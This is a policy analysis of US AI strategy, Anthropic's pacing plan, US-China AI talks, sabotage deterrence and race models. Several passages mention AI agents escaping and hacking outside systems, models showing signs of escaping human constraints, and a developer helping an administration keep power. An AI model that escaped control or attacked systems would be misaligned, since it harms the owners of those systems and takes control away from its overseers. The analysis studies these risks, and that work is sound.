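The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. At its launch, President Trump said America had started the AI race and would win it. The plan called for faster permits for data centres, more AI in government and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. The plan included research on how models work and government tests for national-security risks, but no binding safety duties for developers.

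In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI had offered to cooperate on testing in return for relief from those laws, but the order didn't require companies to cooperate.

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea and cited competition with China, the Washington Post reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned about China and said companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending to need permission. Members of Congress had already written an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, but Saunders reports that the bill due for a vote that week was about who pays for the grid equipment that data centres need.

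Sacks had a point, since Anthropic could slow its own work without anyone's permission, and later did. But a company can't make its competitors slow down, and it takes a legal risk if it agrees with them to slow down together. Leicht and Singer add that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop such an agreement.

At the White House on 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies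 were accepting responsibility. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord's weakness is that a signer can break it without penalty. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside evaluators might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but under the accord a company could still overrule the evaluators.

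The Trump administration shares the developers' goal of staying ahead of China, but not Anthropic's safety reasons for it. Anthropic wants a lead partly because it would let American companies slow down safely, while Trump thinks slowing down would give up the lead. Anthropic's warnings about China have helped it win support for chip controls, but Trump and Johnson used competition with China as a reason not to slow down. A longer lead might not change their minds, because a government that wants to win can always try to extend its lead.

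Sacks also objects to the rules themselves. In October he attacked a draft bill to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

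The arithmetic supports him on that point. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can afford that. But raising the limit to 10²⁶ would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, going by Kaplan's figures. And if the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling fourfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 20 months. Compute alone is a poor way to identify the companies that matter. SB 53 also uses revenue, exempting companies that earn less than $500 million a year, although that could miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

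Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" after Amodei's November essay. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Anthropic did help write the rules it wants, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. But Amodei's proposals would also let the government hold back Anthropic's own models, which a company that only wanted to escape control would be unlikely to seek. A better test would be whether Anthropic still supported the bill after Congress rewrote it without the company's help.

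A binding AI law is unlikely soon. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite there for strict regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against Trump. Binding limits on American developers therefore depend on Trump's consent for most of the period that Anthropic's plan covers.

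### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. The armed forces already used Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to lift either limit. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use against the United States.

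OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The company accepted all lawful uses but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons directed by its models. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

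The Pentagon argued that the law, rather than the company selling a tool, should determine how the armed forces use it. This is a serious argument in a democracy because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The reply is that the law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy personal data in bulk from commercial brokers, and AI can combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. The government could therefore keep a promise to stay within the law and still do much of what Amodei means by mass surveillance.

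The dispute also shows that a company can achieve little by refusing alone. The government needs only one willing supplier, so refusal works only if every capable developer refuses. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to do the same.

Even so, the government found it hard to do without the companies. In September, Leicht and Singer still described Anthropic as one of the companies powering the government's use of advanced AI. This dependence gives developers some bargaining power, but only while their models are clearly better than what the government could get elsewhere.

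### What the allies have agreed to

Four allies supply parts that American AI companies can't quickly replace. All four help keep advanced technology from China, but to different degrees.

| Ally | Main contribution | Restrictions affecting China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No EUV sales, and licences for the more advanced DUV machines |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 |
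| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced chips | Licences for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC since 2025 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Mostly American rules, which also cover Korean memory chips |

These restrictions limit what China can get, but they don't commit the four governments to helping the United States stay ahead. South Korea is in the most awkward position because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China as well as at home. Under a stricter policy, they could lose factories as well as customers.

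The nearest thing to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI that the United States launched in December 2025. Japan and South Korea signed at the start, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined the following month. The declaration isn't a treaty, and members don't have to be democracies. So far, the United States has chosen partners for what they can add to the supply chain.

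The terms Amodei set out in June 2026 are more demanding. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another with AI and against it, and cooperate on job losses. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and pass safeguards against it at home. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which leaves open what the others could do if one broke the rules.

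Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A gap that large would give allies a reason to join, but also a reason to want powerful AI of their own. The administration has already cut off one American supplier in a dispute over contract terms, so a European government might reasonably wonder how Washington would treat a foreign customer.

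The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence on American AI. At a summit in Dublin in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion. She put the cost of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing power by 2030, as EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

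The funding doesn't yet match these aims. Lehane's figures for Stargate come to about $57 billion per gigawatt, and at that price €30 billion would pay for little more than half a gigawatt across all seven sites. The centres would probably also run on American chips. More European computing power would still help the entente strategy, since the compute lead includes allied developers. The centres would suit OpenAI's plan less well if European governments used them to run European models.

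On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signers promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

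In Amodei's coalition, the same countries would control the supply chain and agree on safety. But the United States has led on supply chains, while some of its allies have gone ahead on safety without it. Two of the leading American developers signed a safety declaration with allied governments that the US government did not join. Those allies can do little to enforce safety on American companies, which do most of their work in the United States.

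Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that even a united coalition would be too narrow. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every country, and inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, including those outside the coalition. Ryan also thinks countries are unlikely to follow rules they didn't help write. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyberdefences, yet he finds that they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. He prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international nuclear inspections, which included rivals as well as allies.

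Ryan admits that inspections are harder for biology and software, and recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. The nuclear treaty is also a less equal model than he suggests, because it let five countries keep their weapons while every other member had to go without. Most countries still joined. Poorer countries may accept an unequal bargain if they get something definite in return, such as the right to civilian nuclear technology that the treaty gave them. Amodei offers them shared benefits, but no guaranteed say in the rules.

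### Who could restrain the winner

A coalition of democracies could win and still misuse its advantage. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI rules this out, but its submissions do not explain who would stop a government that did it. Amodei's June essay proposes four limits for the United States:

1. Fully autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislation and senior human officers. A judge or a legal panel might hold an off switch.
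2. Nobody may use such weapons inside the country, and the ban should ideally cover the police.
3. Agencies may not get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk.
4. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, has a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI that the government uses in the case.

The second and third would be the easiest to enforce, because a court can tell fairly easily whether an agency has broken them. An off switch is less reliable, because a judge has to know something is wrong before using it, and secret military operations are hard for judges to follow. Amodei also suggests training the weapons to recognise lawful authority, but developers can't yet reliably keep their agents within much simpler limits.

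The right to AI advice conflicts with other parts of the plan. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and developers may hold back more models to prevent misuse or copying. If an agency used one of those models against a citizen, the citizen could not get equally good advice. The government would have to use a weaker model in such cases, or the developer would have to let defence lawyers use the stronger one.

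None of the four limits is federal law. Until Congress passes them, the United States wouldn't meet the standard that Amodei sets for members of his coalition. Existing institutions offer some protection, and when the government punished Anthropic, a court ruled for the company within weeks. But an administration with a sudden advantage might need only a few months to act, and Amodei warns that Congress can take several years, during which AI changes completely.

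Amodei wants checks on companies too. He compares the danger to the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI companies could influence the tens or hundreds of millions of people who use their products every day. One of his remedies is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose most of the company's directors. This is an unusual restraint for a business, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers, and the trust has no authority over other developers.

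Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but sees this as a reason to give Amodei less power. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was ahead in the competition Amodei complained about. Karpf thinks that companies pursue profit unless regulation changes what is profitable. On that view, voluntary limits are most likely to fail when breaking them would be most profitable.

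Amodei can answer that he is asking for regulation, and that Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law. But the evaluators aren't responsible for judging whether the company is gaining too much political influence, or whether a government is using its models against opponents.

Most of these checks assume that the government will restrain the companies or that the companies will restrain the government. They would be weakest if a developer and an administration worked together, for instance by using an unreleased model to help the administration stay in power. In a Classified Stargate, few outsiders would know this was happening. Soldiers, officials and engineers could still tell a journalist or refuse to take part, but an administration with powerful AI would need fewer of them.

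## What the plans assume about China's response

For an entente strategy to succeed, China has to fall behind in powerful AI without sabotaging American projects, going to war or accelerating enough to catch up. Later it has to accept terms from the countries ahead of it. By early December 2026, the Chinese government had dismissed American calls for a slowdown, agreed to a dialogue and an emergency channel on AI, and kept building up its own chip industry.

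### Why Beijing might hold back

Amodei relies mainly on deterrence. A government that expects to lose a war has little reason to start one, and a coalition with much better AI could also block most cyberattacks. But superior capability deters only once it exists, and while the lead is still growing, China can see that it is falling behind and still has time to act.

Amodei would also have the coalition offer its adversaries a share of AI's benefits, such as new medicines, if they stopped competing. But his "eternal 1991" is named for the collapse of another Communist state, the Soviet Union, so it would be hard to persuade China's ruling party to accept it. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, recounts a conversation in Beijing about how Washington and Moscow came to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. The Chinese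 participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This single remark suggests that some people in Beijing see an agreement with a stronger America as a step towards defeat.

Anthropic adds that the United States would get better terms on AI safety from China if China were far behind. Even if this is true, it might not help if China acted before it fell that far behind.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

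In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would not sit still while a rival gained a decisive lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. It works as follows:

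1. A state sees that a rival is getting close to superintelligence.
2. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone. The state's survival is at risk in both cases.
3. The state therefore decides to stop the project, even at considerable cost.
4. It has many ways to do so. It can start by spying, then use hackers or insiders to spoil training runs without anyone noticing. If that fails, it can openly attack power and cooling systems, and finally it can bomb the data centres.
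5. The rival expects all this, so it doesn't make an open bid for dominance. The same threat restrains the first state.

Katzke and Futerman also expect China to attack an American superintelligence project, and conclude that the two countries should agree not to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if governments managed it well. They want states to tell each other what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and consider inspections. They also favour chip controls and more chipmaking in the United States, so they share much of Anthropic's programme. But on their theory, the clear advantage that the entente strategy seeks would provoke sabotage.

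China's choice depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the American project would succeed if left alone, e the chance that sabotage would stop it, D the harm to China if it succeeded, and C the expected cost of American retaliation. Sabotage makes sense for China if

e × q × D > C.

If the project has a 50% chance of success and sabotage has a 20% chance of stopping it, China gains by acting only if retaliation would do it less than a tenth of D, the harm it would suffer if the project succeeded. Retaliation for a missile strike on American soil would almost certainly do more harm than that, but China might face no retaliation for corrupting a training run in a way that looks like a software fault.

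Sabotage can also help China without stopping the American project. If the American lead is four months, sabotage that delays American developers by four months erases it. If the lead is 18 months, China would have to cause four or five such delays. A large lead gives China more reason to attack, but it also means the United States can absorb more damage before losing that lead.

### Whether sabotage would work

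The theory works only if each side knows how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder to know than the theory assumes. Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not whether it has found a better training method, and going by Kaplan's figures, a single large site can train some frontier models within weeks. Anthropic has also kept some of its best models unreleased for months. China could miss a project that was close to superintelligence, or attack one that was nowhere near it. Spies inside the companies would reduce both risks, so the theory gives each government another reason to place them there.

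Damage to data centres may also be temporary. The best precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It wrecked around a thousand centrifuges, and Iran later installed many more. American AI companies run many data centres and can keep copies of their models in several places. An attack on one company's data centres would leave its competitors running, and its researchers would still have the knowledge they had gained.

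A state has no obvious moment to act, because AI systems have gradually taken over more of the work of building their successors, without a clear event like a nuclear test to mark the change. If it waits for certainty, it may act too late, but if it acts early, it risks a war over a model that would have changed little.

History suggests that governments are cautious about preventive attacks on major powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test. They decided against it, even though they expected a nuclear-armed China to be very dangerous.

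These objections are much stronger against missile strikes than against covert sabotage. Parrack thinks frontier developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and spies who can get in to copy a model's weights can probably also tamper with its training. The company might blame the resulting faults on its own engineers. So a growing lead is more likely to bring years of quiet interference than an attack on a data centre, and the plans would have to allow for lost time and for models altered to misbehave.

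China's known responses have been less drastic than either. Its companies have copied American models and found ways around the chip controls. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China has also shown that it can do a lot of damage by retaliating openly and legally, so it has less need for sabotage. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to an appropriate level, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

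### Taiwan

The compute lead depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims and that lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast. A war or blockade could stop production there without any attack on the United States.

Chip controls change how much each side would lose if chip production in Taiwan stopped. When Chinese companies could freely buy the best TSMC-made chips, a stoppage would have cut off their supply too. The better the controls work, the fewer of those chips China has to lose. Suppose production in Taiwan stopped while the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, and American supply from elsewhere were negligible. Installed chips would keep working, but the American total would stop growing. If China doubled its total every year with chips from its own factories, it would catch up in a little over three years. At 50% growth a year,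 it would take about five and a half.

This overstates China's temptation to invade Taiwan. Chinese chip factories rely on foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and a war would cut off most of them. China also imports huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for its cars and electronics. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, so American supply wouldn't fall to zero. Above all, an invasion could fail and could lead to war with the United States, and chip supply alone is a poor reason to take that risk.

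The more worrying case is that Chinese leaders come to believe they must act on Taiwan soon or never. They wanted Taiwan long before large AI models existed. If they thought American AI would make an invasion impossible within a few years, waiting would look less attractive than it does now. An entente strategy creates this belief if it succeeds visibly but slowly.

The coalition can best protect itself by making an attack unattractive throughout that period, which requires a well-armed Taiwan. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reports that in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, although officials said policy on Taiwan had not changed. If Washington gave up the sale for a trade concession, it would weaken the defence of the factories that its lead in AI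 depends on.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and tighter restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. Two days later, China's commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry responded to one executive's blog post as if the White House had written it.

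The Global Times published the ministry's remarks with comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, made the most precise criticism. He noted that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

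Xiang describes Amodei's position accurately. Amodei would answer that the controls make a slowdown safe for America, but this gives China no reason to join the slowdown. Liu doesn't draw the darker implication of his point, that states spy on and sabotage strategic infrastructure.

China's foreign ministry criticised the warnings about AI as well as the chip policy. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. On the same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media thought the warnings were meant to help America (*U.S. And China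 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, said that Washington's supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought at the time that Beijing's rejection probably reflected its rivalry with Washington and might not last. In an article with Anton Leicht, he expected China's position to change as Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

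His view gained some support two months later, in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month, Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, so the essay was probably not meant only for foreigners. But the essay does not set policy, and China has not offered to slow its developers down.

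China's own proposals for governing AI would give it an equal role in writing the rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Beijing sees the entente strategy as creating such a group. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference there in July 2026. They include many of the countries that Amodei's coalition would need to win over. The Chinese proposals cover human control and fair access at length, but they set no limit on how capable models may become.

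### What the two governments have put in writing

The United States and China held no official talks on AI between 2024 and the summer of 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After many delays, AI became one item in trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

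| Meeting | What the leaders agreed on AI | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | A human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Separate American and Chinese statements |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | None released; Bessent described it on television |

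China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats the modest Lima agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. The agreement required no concession from either side, since neither wanted AI to control its nuclear weapons.

The Chinese and American texts from September nearly match. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel seventh of eight. The Chinese text sets the next exchange for November, and the American text says "by November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

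Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other. This matters because the most useful warning would be embarrassing to give. If a government's AI agents escaped and began attacking foreign computers, it would have to admit this within hours to a rival that might suspect a deliberate attack. The channel could still prevent a war if the government used it to convince its rival that the attack was an accident.

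Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety there, and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which Xi had already said in Washington.

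In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In one version, humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should start without a human. An officer who launched a swarm of drones that then chose its own targets would break the first rule but satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. It is also nearly impossible for either side to check whether a human was involved in the other's decisions.

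None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. They could help prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but China has not accepted the kind of terms that the entente strategy requires. Bessent said in the interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Since May, both governments have described their aim as "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of that month's summit and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for how the two countries should treat each other.

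### Two theories of how to get a deal

Anthropic expects China to concede more as it falls further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* takes a similar view and recommends combining narrow talks with maximum pressure. It argues that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is reluctant to make strong commitments or keep them.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think pressure alone will fail. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will never sign a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States offer a mutual deal, in which it accepts restraint too, and threaten to throttle China's AI development if Beijing refuses. Chip controls are the obvious way to do that.

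A rough model shows where the two theories differ. Suppose Beijing values equal standing in AI at 100, a stable second place at 40, and either being left far behind or a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI at 0. A deal would prevent the catastrophe. If China refuses the deal, it has a chance c of catching up and a chance d of catastrophe, so refusing is worth 100 × c × (1 − d).

| What Beijing believes | c | d | Value of refusing | Would it accept second place? |
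|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can probably catch up, and AI is fairly safe | 60% | 10% | 54 | No |
| American pressure will probably keep China behind | 30% | 10% | 27 | Yes |
| China can probably catch up, but AI is very dangerous | 60% | 50% | 30 | Yes |

American pressure makes refusal less attractive to China in both theories, but they differ on what China gets for signing. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while the chip controls stay in place, and Anthropic hopes the lead will keep growing. If Beijing expected to fall further behind even after signing, the deal might be worth only 20 to it, and it would refuse under all three sets of beliefs. The pressure works as a threat only if China can avoid it by agreeing. If Washington promised to ease the pressure in return for Chinese restraint, the deal would be worth at least 40.

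The last row of the table does not depend on American pressure. If the Qiushi essay reflects growing fear among Chinese leaders, that fear could do more to bring about an agreement than another year of American lead. Both governments would then benefit from evidence of dangerous behaviour in Chinese models, and sharing safety research would help to produce it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests such sharing as one possible result of the talks.

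If Anthropic is right, China should concede more as the American lead grows. If Salib and Goldstein are right, China will keep rejecting any deal that makes that lead permanent, and will negotiate seriously only when the United States offers to restrain itself too.

Events so far fit the second prediction slightly better. China dismissed a proposed slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but accepted a dialogue and an incident channel that treat the two countries equally. However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that China wanted a dialogue anyway, so its agreement isn't much of a concession. Neither prediction has been properly tested, because the American lead is far short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has in mind and Washington has never offered to slow down, an idea Trump himself rejected.

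Both sides can cite the Cold War. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed to give them up once international controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs in the meantime. The first treaty limiting the two countries' missile forces came in 1972, when they were roughly equal. These events support Salib and Goldstein. A 1987 agreement is closer to what Anthropic expects. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its medium-range missiles after the United States had deployed new ones in Europe and the Soviet economy had weakened, although the United States gave up its medium-range missiles too.

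A deal like the one Salib and Goldstein want would be hard for Washington to offer because China could take the chips and then break its promise. Singer says the science of verifying what AI companies do is still at an early stage. Trump has already given away some leverage by allowing H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, without asking China for any restraint on AI. Congress may soon remove more of his leverage by banning Blackwell sales. A ban he can't lift would make the controls more durable, which Anthropic wants, but he couldn't offer to lift it in exchange for anything.

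In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group compares deal-making over technology controls with strict enforcement and expects the United States to end up somewhere between the two. Washington might then pursue both at once without much connection between them, as it did in November, when the new rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up more of the agenda than AI.

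## What a lead could buy, and what happens if it shrinks

A developer with a lead can slow down for safety and still finish first, as long as the delay is shorter than the lead. Suppose American developers working at full speed are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability, and Chinese developers are 4 months behind and moving just as fast. The Americans could take up to 16 months, working at 75% of full speed. With an 18-month lead, they could take up to 30 months, working at 40% of full speed.

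On current figures, this buffer is too short for what its supporters want to do with it. Amodei thinks developers could spend an "extra year or two" on safety work without giving up the American lead, but that lead is only three to ten months. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead, slower Chinese progress, or a way for developers to slow down without losing ground.

### How a close race makes the leader less careful

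*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the standard formal treatment, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

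A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if

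s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

In the model, the leader will be no safer than Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the leader and its rival and e is the enmity between them. If enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is 0.1, the chance is 90%. Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the gap, so the model supports reconciling with a rival as much as outrunning one.

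The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The right-hand column is higher throughout, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish how capable their AI systems are, and this may have a downside, judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the model leaves out the main benefit of publishing, which is that nobody can check a pacing agreement without such measurements.

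The model simplifies the race in other ways too. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't change it later. Nobody can regulate the teams, and they can't sign an agreement. Safety always slows a team down in the model, although in practice a failed safety test or an escaped agent can delay a developer by months. Every team also feels the same enmity towards every other, which doesn't fit a race that includes both American and Chinese competitors.

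A simple extension applies the Δ/e limit to each rival separately. In an invented example, an American developer is 0.1 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1. The American rival limits the developer's safety to 0.5 and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.3, so China is the tighter constraint. Doubling the lead over China raises that limit to 0.6, but the American rival still limits safety to 0.5. The example shows why chip controls could allow some caution and why, after a point, only rules that bind American companies could allow more.

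### Parrack's case that slowing down is affordable

Parrack thinks the American lead in compute makes pacing feasible. For instance, companies could cap the compute they use for research and keep selling their existing models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made an earlier version of the argument. It put the American share of AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. RAND thought this lead was valuable because it let the United States deploy AI widely, try more approaches and support several strong companies at once.

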